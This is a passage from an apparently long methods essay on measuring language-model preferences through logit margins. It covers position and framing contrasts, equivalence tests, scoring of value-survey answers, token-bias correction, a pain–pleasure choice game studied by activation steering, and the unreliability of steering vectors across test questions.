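- serial position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/4 = −0.3
- residual check = (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄)/4 = +0.1

The update recommends "Waterfall" in e₁ and e₂ and "Agile" in e₃ and e₄, so a positive framing contrast means the model favours the update's word. "Waterfall" comes last in e₁ and e₄ and first in e₂ and e₃, so a negative position contrast means the model favours the first document. The residual compares prompts that begin with the guideline with those that begin with the update. Each group has "Waterfall" once in each position and once in each role, so the residual should be close to zero unless something has gone wrong.

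Suppose the model gave "Waterfall" an extra nat in every version. All four margins would rise by 1, and word preference would rise to 2.5. The other three contrasts would stay the same, because each adds two of the margins and subtracts the other two.

All four invented margins are positive, so a researcher who recorded only the more probable answer would see no effect of order or framing.

Each of these contrasts is a half-effect, the distance from a midpoint to one extreme. In the example, the average margin is 0.7 nats when the guideline recommends "Waterfall" and 2.3 nats when the update does. The full swing is 1.6 nats, twice the framing contrast of 0.8. The distinction matters when converting to odds, because 0.8 nats multiplies the odds by 2.2, while 1.6 nats multiplies them by 5.0. All of Fitch's tables give half-effects.

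Researchers often swap only the order of the documents, which measures the effect of position but not of framing. With e₁ and e₂ alone, the average margin is 2.3 nats in favour of the update's word. Of this, 1.5 nats come from the preference for "Waterfall", but a researcher could mistake the whole margin for an effect of framing.

In pilot runs without counterbalancing, word preference produced an artificial swing of 1.58 nats, about three times the full position swing of 0.53 nats in the main study. Fitch calls it six times the position effect because he compares the full artificial swing with a half-effect of 0.265 nats. Fitch considers the pilot data too weak to support any of the main findings and includes them only to show the size of the problem.

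Counterbalancing removes a bias from the average, but the model still has it. If a model always strongly favoured the first document, the four margins might be −3, +3, +3 and −3. Word preference and framing would both be zero, and the bias would appear only in the position contrast, at −3. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) describes this problem in questions about values, where a model that always gives the same answer letter looks neutral after averaging.

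### The advantage of coming first

Fitch started with 15 pairs of project-management nouns, such as "Scrum" and "Kanban", and kept 13. Fitch dropped the pair "Queue" and "Roster" because one of the words takes two tokens, and "Spec" and "Brief" because their residual was too large in one condition.

The ten test conditions varied the wording around the same disagreement. Headers were either neutral, such as "Document A", or framed, such as "Official Guideline". The body texts either differed only in the answer word, were reworded, or were "loaded", meaning that the sentences themselves presented the advice as official or new. Fitch also varied how often a fixed phrase, such as "is" followed by the answer, appeared in the prompt.

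Most conditions needed four prompts per pair. The four conditions with reworded text needed eight, because either document could have either wording. That makes 56 prompts per pair, or 784 forward passes (single runs of the model) for the 14 pairs with single-token answers.

| Headers | Text | Fixed phrases | Position half-effect (nats) | 95% interval | Pairs favouring the first document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
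| Neutral | Identical | 0 | −0.884 | −1.074 to −0.708 | 13 of 13 |
| Framed | Identical | 2 | −0.679 | −0.848 to −0.520 | 13 of 13 |
| Neutral | Reworded | 0 | −0.635 | −0.902 to −0.452 | 13 of 13 |
| Framed | Identical | 0 | −0.569 | −0.739 to −0.429 | 13 of 13 |
| Neutral | Identical | 2 | −0.485 | −0.611 to −0.283 | 12 of 13 |
| Framed | Reworded | 0 | −0.482 | −0.603 to −0.345 | 13 of 13 |
| Neutral | Reworded | 1 | −0.377 | −0.496 to −0.227 | 12 of 13 |
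| Framed | Loaded | 0 | −0.265 | −0.421 to −0.137 | 10 of 13 |
| Framed | Loaded | 2 | −0.205 | −0.308 to −0.068 | 11 of 13 |
| Framed | Reworded | 1 | −0.172 | −0.278 to −0.066 | 10 of 13 |

The model favoured the first document on average in every condition, but the strength of the preference, in nats, varied about fivefold with the wording of the headers and text. Moving a word from the second document to the first multiplied its odds by 1.4 in the weakest condition and by 5.9 in the strongest. Fitch concludes that the size of a position effect is a property of the prompt template, so there is no general figure in nats for the advantage of putting a document first.

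Fitch computed the intervals from 9,999 resamples with the BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap, which adjusts the ends of the interval when the resampled means are skewed. Some intervals therefore extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other.

The intervals reflect only the variation between word pairs. The interval for the strongest condition contains none of the other nine estimates, so it indicates how far the result might move with similar words in the same template, but not what would happen in a different template.

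Fitch also tested whether the preference arose because the fixed phrases led the model to copy the first word after them. If so, removing the phrases should have weakened the preference. With neutral headers and identical text, removing them strengthened it by 0.400 nats. With framed headers, removing them weakened it by 0.110 nats, but the interval for that change includes zero.

Fitch attributes the stronger preferences to word-for-word repetition between the documents. Without fixed phrases, rewording the text under neutral headers reduced the effect from 0.884 to 0.635 nats. This evidence is less clear, because the reworded conditions average over two assignments of wording to documents, while the identically worded conditions have only one. Fitch acknowledges that this averaging alone could make the effect look smaller.

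Other models also favour the first document in some tests. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. They compared the logits of "YES" and "NO" with the pages in both orders. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second. Reversing the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model.

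The order effect can also reverse. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven open models a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite forecasts. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last. In a text-only test in *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), order effects ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Fitch's finding that the first document has an advantage therefore may not hold for other models or kinds of document.

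### Framing against position

To compare framing with position, Fitch used the condition with loaded text and no fixed phrases. One document had the form "Agile is the required configuration for project planning, per official guidelines". The other described its word as "the newly updated specification for project planning, effective now".

The framing half-effect was +1.054 nats in favour of the update (95% interval 0.907 to 1.258), about four times as large as the position half-effect of −0.265 nats. The full swings are twice these sizes, 2.11 and 0.53 nats, which multiply the odds by 8.2 and 1.7.

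Fitch also gives a ratio of 3.76, calculated from the absolute size of each pair's effects. Three pairs slightly favoured the last document, so they partly cancel the other ten in the ordinary average and make the position effect look smaller. Fitch considers the average difference between the two absolute effects, 0.774 nats, more reliable than either ratio. Adding the fixed phrases halved the framing effect to about 0.515 nats and reduced the ratio to about 2.5, so the ratio also depends on the template.

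The average word preference in this condition was +0.003 nats, which means only that the preferences of the 13 pairs balanced out. Individual pairs may still have had strong ones. Fitch takes the average as proof that counterbalancing had cancelled the model's word preferences, but that cancellation follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the average being near zero. In the invented example, word preference was 1.5 nats and the other contrasts were still correct.

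The framing figure is also a net difference. It shows that this model favoured text presented as a new update over text presented as an official guideline, but a small figure could result from two strong effects that offset each other. Fitch always changed the header and the text together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Labels affect other models differently. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested whether an outdated document would override an answer that the model had got right without it. For a Qwen model, describing the document as the "most current" multiplied the odds of this by 2.61 (0.96 nats). For a Llama model, the factor was 1.19, which was not statistically significant. These are odds across questions, whereas Fitch's are odds between two tokens.

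Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how source labels affect 13 open models, including three from the earlier Gemma 3 family. They gave each model two tables with conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, in both orders. To isolate the effect of the source, they measured how much an answer's probability changed when they labelled the tables with sources such as a government agency or a social media user. Most models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's.

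Schuster and colleagues measured these changes in probabilities rather than nats, so the size of an effect depends partly on where the model started.

### When is an effect too small to matter?

A result that doesn't differ significantly from zero is weak evidence that there is no effect, because a small sample may be too noisy to reveal one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a better method, two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher decides how large an effect would have to be to matter, and sets a bound at that size on each side of zero. One test checks whether the data rule out effects at or below the lower bound, and the other does the same for effects at or above the upper bound. If the data rule out both ranges, the researcher can treat the effect as too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely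 between the bounds.

Fitch tested whether the position effect in each of ten conditions fell between −0.15 and +0.15 nats, and none passed. In eight, the entire 90% interval was below −0.15, which is evidence that the preference for the first document exceeds 0.15 nats. In the other two, the intervals ran from −0.262 to −0.082 and from −0.293 to −0.091, so those effects differ from zero but may or may not fall within the bounds.

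Even a small or zero effect can fail an equivalence test when the sample is small. Lakens points out that the interval may then be wider than the space between the bounds, so no result can pass. This happened in Fitch's two neutral conditions without fixed phrases, where the 90% intervals were 0.31 and 0.38 nats wide but the bounds were 0.30 nats apart. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so narrowing the wider interval to 0.15 nats would take about 80 pairs.

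Fitch gives no reason for choosing a threshold of 0.15 nats. The threshold applies to half-effects, so a "trivial" effect could still produce a full swing of 0.30 nats, enough to move a two-way probability from 46% to 54%. As in Mohammadi's flight experiment, whether a swing changes the answer depends on how close the margin is to zero. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found the same pattern in investment choices. Moving an option within the list changed the logit difference, but affected the choice only when the options were nearly tied.

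Lakens recommends setting the bounds before collecting data and, ideally, basing them on a theory or on costs and benefits. For two conflicting documents, a developer could base the bounds on how often swapping their order changes the answer.

### Words for the size of a margin

Fitch includes a guide that describes a margin of 1 nat as a "strong preference" and one of 2 nats as an "overwhelming preference". At 2 nats, the other answer still has 12% of the two-way probability, and few people would call that preference overwhelming.

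The main framing result can be applied to a pair for which the model has no word preference and the framing and position effects are average. If the update comes first, the margin for its word is 1.054 + 0.265 = 1.32 nats, and its two-way probability is 79%. If the update comes second, the margin is 1.054 − 0.265 = 0.79 nats and the probability is 69%. The update's word is more probable in both orders, but sampling between the two words would still produce the guideline's word 21% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second.

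Labels can be even more misleading when they describe an average. In the grammar tests, the base models had mean margins between 2.1 and 3.1 nats, which Fitch's guide would call overwhelming, but they gave the incorrect sentence the higher probability in about a quarter of the pairs. The guide also describes a margin of zero as indifference, with the model "guessing", although both words could be very unlikely. It is safer to give the odds or the two-way probability, and to state whether the number describes one prompt, an average or a half-effect.

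### How far the results extend

Fitch tested one small model with short English prompts, two documents and a single question format. Retrieval systems often use many more documents, and much longer ones. Fitch also picked the 13 word pairs by hand, looking for words that could plausibly replace each other and for which the model had no strong initial preference, so the pairs are not a random sample of a wider vocabulary.

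Fitch dropped a pair from every condition if, in any one of them, its word preference exceeded 2 nats or its residual exceeded 0.5 nats, in either direction. Only the pair "Spec" and "Brief" was dropped, because its residual was 0.602 nats in the condition that supplied the main framing result. Fitch notes that this exclusion partly explains that condition's low residual of 0.011 nats. Restoring the pair would raise the residual to about 0.05 nats and change the gap between framing and position only from 0.774 to 0.806.

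Some other checks failed. The framing contrast should have been near zero in the eight conditions without loaded text, but in five of them it was not. The residual check failed in one of the ten conditions. The largest discrepancy was about 0.16 nats, only 15.1% of the main framing effect but nearly as large as the weakest position effect.

Fitch doesn't report the candidate mass either. A pre-trained model might continue these prompts with a new line, another question or a phrase such as "The answer is", so it is unclear how often this model would have written either word.

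## Questions about values and trade-offs: which tokens are scored

The recommendations in Fitch's documents were single words, so the first token of the answer was enough to compute a margin. Answers to questions about values are harder to score. For example, a survey question about how important family is in your life might have four options, from "A. Very important" to "D. Not at all important". A researcher can compare the probabilities of the four letters or of the four complete answers, or have the model write replies and count how often it chooses each option. The researcher can reach different conclusions about the same model's values depending on the method.

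### Three formulas for one question

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared the three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll of people's beliefs. Each method gives a probability for every answer option.

The first-token method takes the logits of the option letters at the start of the reply and applies softmax to those letters alone. If option i has the logit zᵢ,

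p_token(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The log of the ratio between two of these probabilities is the single-token margin.

The whole-answer method scores complete answers such as "A. Very important". It uses perplexity (PPL), the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, which is lower for more predictable text:

p_seq(i) = (1/PPLᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/PPLⱼ).

The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so this formula compares options by their per-token margins.

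For the sampled-text method, the model writes N replies, of which nᵢ choose option i:

p_text(i) = nᵢ / N.

Shen and colleagues drew ten replies at temperature 1. A reply with no valid option added an equal fraction to every option's count, so a model that refused ten times would have the same counts as one that chose every option equally often. Such studies often draw five samples, which will usually miss an option whose probability is 10%.

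### How stable are the answers?

Shen and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, as well as some versions without instruction tuning. They asked each question in three styles. One was a plain instruction, one started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one included a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also changed the labels, for example by giving "Very important" the letter D instead of A, or by using the digits 0 to 3.

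None of these changes affects the meaning of the question, but they often altered the preferred option under all three methods. Larger models were more stable, and the whole-answer method was the most stable on average. In the Llama and Qwen families, sampled text was more stable than first-token scores under relabelling, but neither method was consistently better across prompt styles. *Look at the Text* (2024) had found that written answers were more robust than first-token choices in multiple-choice tests.

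Some of the whole-answer method's stability may come from its formula, which divides each answer's score by its length in tokens. Suppose the letters A and B have a margin of 2 nats, and the model then copies out the rest of either option with near certainty. If both answers have four tokens, the per-token margin is only 0.5 nats, and the two-way probability of A falls from 0.88 to 0.62. Flatter distributions move less when the prompt changes, so the method does well on one of the study's two measures, Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Flattening can't explain the results on the other measure, the share of questions on which the top option changed, because dividing both scores by the same length leaves the same option ahead. The whole-answer method had the lowest rate of such changes for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral.

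Stability alone isn't enough. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative, so they also tested whether the measured values were related to anything else.

### From stated values to actions

In one of these tests, the researchers told the model which country the respondent came from and checked whether its answers moved closer to that country's survey results. For most models, first-token probabilities improved the most. Sampled text barely changed for several models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

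The other test concerned behaviour. For every survey question, GPT-4-turbo wrote ten everyday scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, a character's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home, and the character either prepares a room or proposes an assisted living facility. The model under test rated each action separately. Shen and colleagues then correlated these ratings with the probability the model had given to the matching end of the survey scale.

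Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, and those for some smaller models were negative or not significant. A correlation of 0.3 means one measure accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other. The highest correlations, about 0.4, came from sampled text with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models.

This is weaker evidence about behaviour than it may seem, because rating an action is another way of answering a questionnaire. The scenarios also involve more than one value, so someone devoted to family could still have good reasons to prefer assisted living. But if survey answers predict a model's other stated judgements poorly, there is little reason to expect them to predict what it does.

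*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) found a similar gap across 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations. A model's ratings agreed more closely with its forced choices than with its spontaneous answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reports that the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free text in *STONIC* was 0.04. In *GYROval*'s own tests of twenty models, changing the role, topic, language or temperature could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order.

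### Is the model about to answer the question?

First-token scoring assumes that the reply begins with an option. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, showed that this assumption could fail badly for the models of the time. On 414 opinion questions, the option with the most probable letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for Llama 2 70B. Many of the written replies were refusals, but first-token scoring still assigned them a letter.

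Newer models still have the problem. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models agreed with themselves across formats when predicting how particular people would answer political surveys. The options were presented in full or with letters, and in the original or reverse order. Agreement across the four formats was measured with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

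| Method | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Model must write one of the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Model writes freely, then classifies its reply | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Written answers became much more consistent in larger models, while first-token scores did not.

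Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, describe a failure that is harder to notice. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly and allowed the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Scoring only those five numbers gave normal-looking forecasts. But in one test of a Qwen3 model, the most probable next token was a letter on 118 of 120 prompts. The model was about to answer the quoted question, and the candidate mass of the five numbers was negligible.

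Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would answer correctly, with an average AUC of 0.49. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next, the average AUC rose to 0.62.

A margin can still be informative when its candidate tokens have low total probability. Guo and colleagues also examined a confidence measure that scores "True" and "False" after asking a model about its own answer to a question. In the Qwen3 models, the two words together typically had a probability below one in ten million. The probability of "True", normalized over the two words, still predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUC of 0.66 on one set of questions and 0.86 on another. Low mass is a reason to check a margin against an independent outcome before relying on it.

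### Bias towards "A" or "No"

A model may also favour a particular answer token whatever the question. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, balanced across the four answers, in which LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested twelve models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families and found a moderate bias towards "No" on yes/no questions.

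Their correction uses a calibration set of about 100 questions with equal numbers of each correct answer. They average the log-probability of each answer token over this set and subtract the average from that token's log-probability on every other question. For yes/no questions, this amounts to

corrected margin = margin − mean margin on the calibration set.

Suppose half of the correct answers are "Yes", but the model's average log-probability is −1.9 for "Yes" and −0.7 for "No". The mean margin for "Yes" is then −1.2 nats. On a new question, the model gives "Yes" −1.1 and "No" −0.6, a margin of −0.5, so its answer is "No". Subtracting the mean margin gives −0.5 + 1.2 = +0.7, which changes the answer to "Yes".

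The correction raised base Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of yes/no reading questions from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version had less bias and improved only from 86.6% to 88.7%. Accuracy on four-option knowledge questions changed by less than one percentage point for both versions.

Corrections seldom transferred. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the correction's benefit. Transfers succeeded 10% of the time when the correction came from a different model or prompt format, and 22% of the time when it came from a different dataset.

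This is a serious limitation for research on values, where questions have no correct answers that could be used to balance a calibration set. If a model tends to answer "Yes" when asked whether things are important, its average margin combines a bias towards the word with a real tendency to call things important. Subtracting that average would remove both. Estimating the correction from factual questions is risky because corrections usually failed to transfer between datasets.

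Counterbalancing works even when questions have no correct answers. Suppose the margin for "Yes" is +2.0 nats when the model is asked whether family is important, and +0.4 nats when it is asked whether family is unimportant. Half the difference, 0.8 nats, is the preference for calling family important, and half the sum, 1.2 nats, is the bias towards "Yes". This calculation assumes that the bias is the same for both wordings.

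### Several spellings of one answer

The same visible answer can correspond to several tokens. In many vocabularies, "A" and "A" with a leading space are separate tokens. Shen and colleagues found that some models, such as Bloomz, assign more probability to the version with the space. Scoring one version instead of the other could change the preferred option on more than half of the questions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that published studies handle the space differently.

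The remedy is to add the probabilities of all the versions, since the model can write only one of them at a given position. With log-probabilities or logits, this means exponentiating, adding and taking the logarithm again, an operation called log-sum-exp:

pooled score = log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …).

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to two digits.

| Answer | Without space | With space | Total |
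|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The tokens without a space, scored alone, give a margin of log(0.05/0.15), or −1.10 nats, which favours "3". The pooled margin is log(0.50/0.17), or +1.08 nats, which favours "2". Averaging the log-probabilities instead would be wrong, because a version of an answer that the model almost never writes would lower that answer's score.

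Pooling at the first position doesn't cover replies such as "My answer is 2" and can't separate options that begin with the same token. Guo and colleagues found that one model's tokens for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 all started with the same space marker, so the first token could not distinguish the five forecasts.

### A choice between points and pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling and colleagues had models play a game in which they choose 1, 2 or 3, receive that many points, and try to maximise their points. In one version, choosing 3 also brings pain of a stated intensity. In another, choosing 2 brings pleasure. For four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, most replies switched away from the highest score in at least one case once the pain or pleasure was intense enough.

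In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) used the game to study the internal workings of Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model from 2024. They gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, such as "extremely mild" or "excruciating". They first sampled 50 replies for each intensity at temperature 1.

| Condition | Valid replies | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
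|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Choosing 3 brings pain (number) | 498 | 494 | 0 |
| Choosing 3 brings pain (words) | 399 | 393 | 2 |
| Choosing 2 brings pleasure (number) | 497 | 486 | 4 |
| Choosing 2 brings pleasure (words) | 400 | 1 | 397 |

The model almost always gave up a point to avoid pain, even when the pain was very mild. It nearly always accepted pleasure when the prompt rated it with a number, but nearly always ignored it when the prompt used words. A stable preference for pleasure should not depend on the format of the rating.

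For the internal experiments, Bianco and Shiller measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3" at the start of the reply, after pooling the single-token versions of each digit. The mean margin was 1.25 nats, or odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of "2".

They then changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and measured the margin again. To find a direction for the change, they subtracted the average activation on pain prompts from the average on pleasure prompts. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs is a form of steering. The model has 42 layers, numbered from 0.

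| Intervention at the last token of the prompt | Margin shift (nats) |
|---|---|
| Layer 15: 200 units towards pleasure | +0.94 |
| Layer 15: 200 units towards pain | −1.56 |
| Layer 15: replace the activation with the pain or pleasure average | 0.00 |
| Layer 15: remove the part along the pain–pleasure direction | −0.125 |
| Layer 14, attention output: largest shifts from steering | +2.00 and −2.19 |
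| Layer 13: 200 units towards pleasure | −0.69 |
| Layer 13: 200 units towards pain | +0.56 |

Steering along the pain–pleasure direction at layer 15 by one or two units had almost no effect. To check the procedure, Bianco and Shiller also steered along the direction that separates the two digits in the model's output weights, which must change the margin if the software works. The margin shifted by +50 and −59 nats. The pain–pleasure direction does influence the choice somewhat, but only under large changes that may put the model in states it would never reach by itself. Removing that direction at layer 15 made little difference, so the choice doesn't depend much on it there.

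The direction of the layer 15 effect is also hard to reconcile with pain avoidance. In the pain prompts, choosing 3 brings the pain, so steering towards pain should favour "2". Instead, it favoured "3" by enough to make the margin slightly negative. This is possibly because the pain prompts attach a consequence to choosing 3 and the pleasure prompts attach one to choosing 2, so the steering direction may partly represent which digit has the consequence.

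The margin doesn't match the sampled replies either. When Bianco and Shiller replaced single attention heads that turned out to have no effect, the mean margin was 1.25 nats for both pain and pleasure prompts. At that margin, "3" should make up about 22% of the replies that are either 2 or 3, or roughly 110 of the 494 replies to numerical pain, but there were none. Getting 0 in 494 suggests a margin above 5 nats. The gap could come from different prompts or formatting, or from replies that didn't begin with a digit.

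A margin of 1.25 nats shows only that "2" was more probable than "3" on these prompts. Measuring the effect of pain requires comparing that margin with the one from an otherwise identical prompt that doesn't mention pain, but the study doesn't report a margin for the version without pain or pleasure. The sampled replies do include that comparison, and they show that describing option 3 as painful makes this model choose 2.

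Researchers would need further controls to call this a preference about pain. They could attach the pain to other digits or replace it with a penalty described in neutral terms. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) warns that models may rely on the everyday meaning of "pain" and "pleasure" or simply compare the stated intensities. Even a preference that survived these controls would not show that the model feels anything. Bianco and Shiller make the same point, noting that learned associations between words could produce their results.

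### Do token probabilities measure the right thing?

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers expect token probabilities to serve conflicting purposes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If a model is continuing a text about a toss, the probability of "heads" should match how often people write "heads" in such texts. If a user asks the model to predict the toss, the probability should be 1, because the model will be right most often if it always answers "heads". If the user wants the chance of heads, it should be 0.6. They recommend asking the model to state the probability in its answer, though they acknowledge that such statements are often poorly calibrated.

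Their argument also applies to the size of a margin. A model that has learned to give the best answer may put nearly all of its probability on an option that it ranks only slightly higher. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives an example from mathematics problems. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.995, but forcing the model to start with a much less likely token hardly changed how often it reached the correct answer. In the base model, whose probabilities were more spread out, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth. A margin of 5 nats in a tuned model may therefore reflect a tendency to concentrate probability on one answer more than it reflects a strong preference.

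Researchers who use token probabilities reply that direct questions can underestimate a model's knowledge. Hu and Levy showed in 2023 that direct questions about English grammar revealed less knowledge than sentence probabilities did, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) recounts. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), Llama-2-70B assigned the correct response a higher log-probability on every item of a comprehension test, although yes/no answers had suggested poor understanding. Wagner and Abend object that continuing a sentence and answering a question about it are different tasks, so a gap between the results need not be a defect.

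The reply is strongest when the candidates match in wording and length. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examined general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". The probabilities that models assigned to these statements agreed with human ratings less well than the models' answers did, probably because the statements shared no words and their probabilities also reflected word frequency and length.

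Choices between options allow a more direct reply, because the researcher wants to know which option the model will pick and no probability of an outside event is involved. Mohammadi checked the rescaled probabilities of "A" and "B" by running every model with no other answer allowed. These probabilities still describe a choice made under one prompt. When Mohammadi added a sentence that only identified the respondent as a consumer, Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to about one half, a margin shift of roughly −2.4 nats.

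## Steering experiments: what an average margin hides

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to make a trait such as short-sightedness or flattery more or less likely. Bianco and Shiller's pain–pleasure direction was one example. Researchers usually judge a vector by how far it moves the average margin on a set of test questions, but the average can rise even when the margin falls on a third of them.

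The most common steering method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each training question has two lettered answers, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The researcher appends each letter in turn, records the activations at that letter in one layer of the model, and subtracts the activations for the answer without the trait from those for the answer with it. The steering vector is the average of these differences across all training questions. To steer, the researcher multiplies the vector by a number that sets the strength and adds the result to the same layer's activations while the model answers new questions. A negative multiplier pushes the model away from the trait.

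### From margins to a slope

One test question asks the model to choose between "(A) 100 dollars after a week" and "(B) 10 dollars right now". The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so a letter should come next. If the trait is short-sightedness, the measure is the logit of "B" minus the logit of "A". This is the single-token margin, with the answer that shows the trait as the first candidate.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) averaged this margin over the test questions at each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Plotting the mean margin against the multiplier gives a propensity curve. Rimsky and colleagues had drawn such curves with two-way probabilities, but Tan and colleagues expected margins to change more linearly with the activations. They fitted a least-squares line to each curve and called its slope steerability.

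Here is an invented curve with five points:

| Multiplier | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin (nats) | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Because these multipliers average zero, the slope is the sum of each multiplier times its margin, divided by the sum of the squared multipliers:

steerability = (1.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 1.5) / (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) = 3.5 / 2.5 = 1.4.

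Each extra unit of strength therefore adds about 1.4 nats to the mean margin. For a question whose margin rises by that average amount, each unit multiplies the odds of the short-sighted answer by 4.1.

Fitting a separate line to each question and averaging the slopes would also give 1.4, because the formula weights every question's margins the same way. A steerability of 1.4 could therefore come from questions that all have slopes near 1.4, or from a set in which half the slopes are +4.0 and half are −1.2.

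Fitting a straight line has some theoretical support. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses a simplified model in which steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)), where M(z) does not depend on α, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The margin between tokens a and b therefore changes by α × (M(a) − M(b)), which is proportional to the strength.

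Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 traits and had GPT-4.1 rate the written replies. Trait scores, however, rose only at low strengths, then peaked and fell, while the text became steadily less coherent. A slope fitted at low strengths is therefore a poor guide to what the model will write under strong steering.

### Questions that move the wrong way

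Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, mostly model-written questions about personas, opinions and risky AI behaviour, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They computed steerability for each question and found that it varied widely within every dataset. They called questions with negative steerability anti-steerable, and in several datasets these made up nearly half of the questions.

For willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, which was easy to steer, the slopes formed one cluster around the median. For short-sightedness, they formed two clusters, both some distance from the median, so the median described few questions. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model.

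In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would produce more reliable vectors. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. For each of 36 datasets, they used 250 questions to build a vector and 500 others to test it on Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured the margin shift, the steered margin minus the unsteered one, at a multiplier of 1.

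Averaged over the datasets, the mean margin rose for all seven prompt types, and no type was clearly best. Yet the margin fell in 29% to 43% of the test samples, and in individual datasets the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Braun (2025) gives more detail in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. In the six most steerable datasets, the mean shift was between 2.12 and 3.15 nats, which multiplies the odds by 8 to 23, but the margin still fell in 9.5% to 22.5% of samples, compared with about half in the six least steerable datasets.

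Datasets that responded well to one prompt type usually responded well to the others, but the correlation was much weaker for individual questions and sometimes negative. A researcher therefore can't assume that the questions that showed reversals with one vector will also show them with another.

The average effect of steering can be very reproducible. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose 109 steering settings for four models and seven behaviours using one set of questions, then tested them on another. The mean gain in two-way probability was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, and the gains for individual settings had a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. Random vectors of the same size had almost no average effect. These results show that the vectors have a specific effect on average, but not that they have it on every question. If the effect is reversed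 on a third of the questions, a new sample from the same source will have about the same share of reversals and about the same mean.

### Two sets of shifts with the same mean

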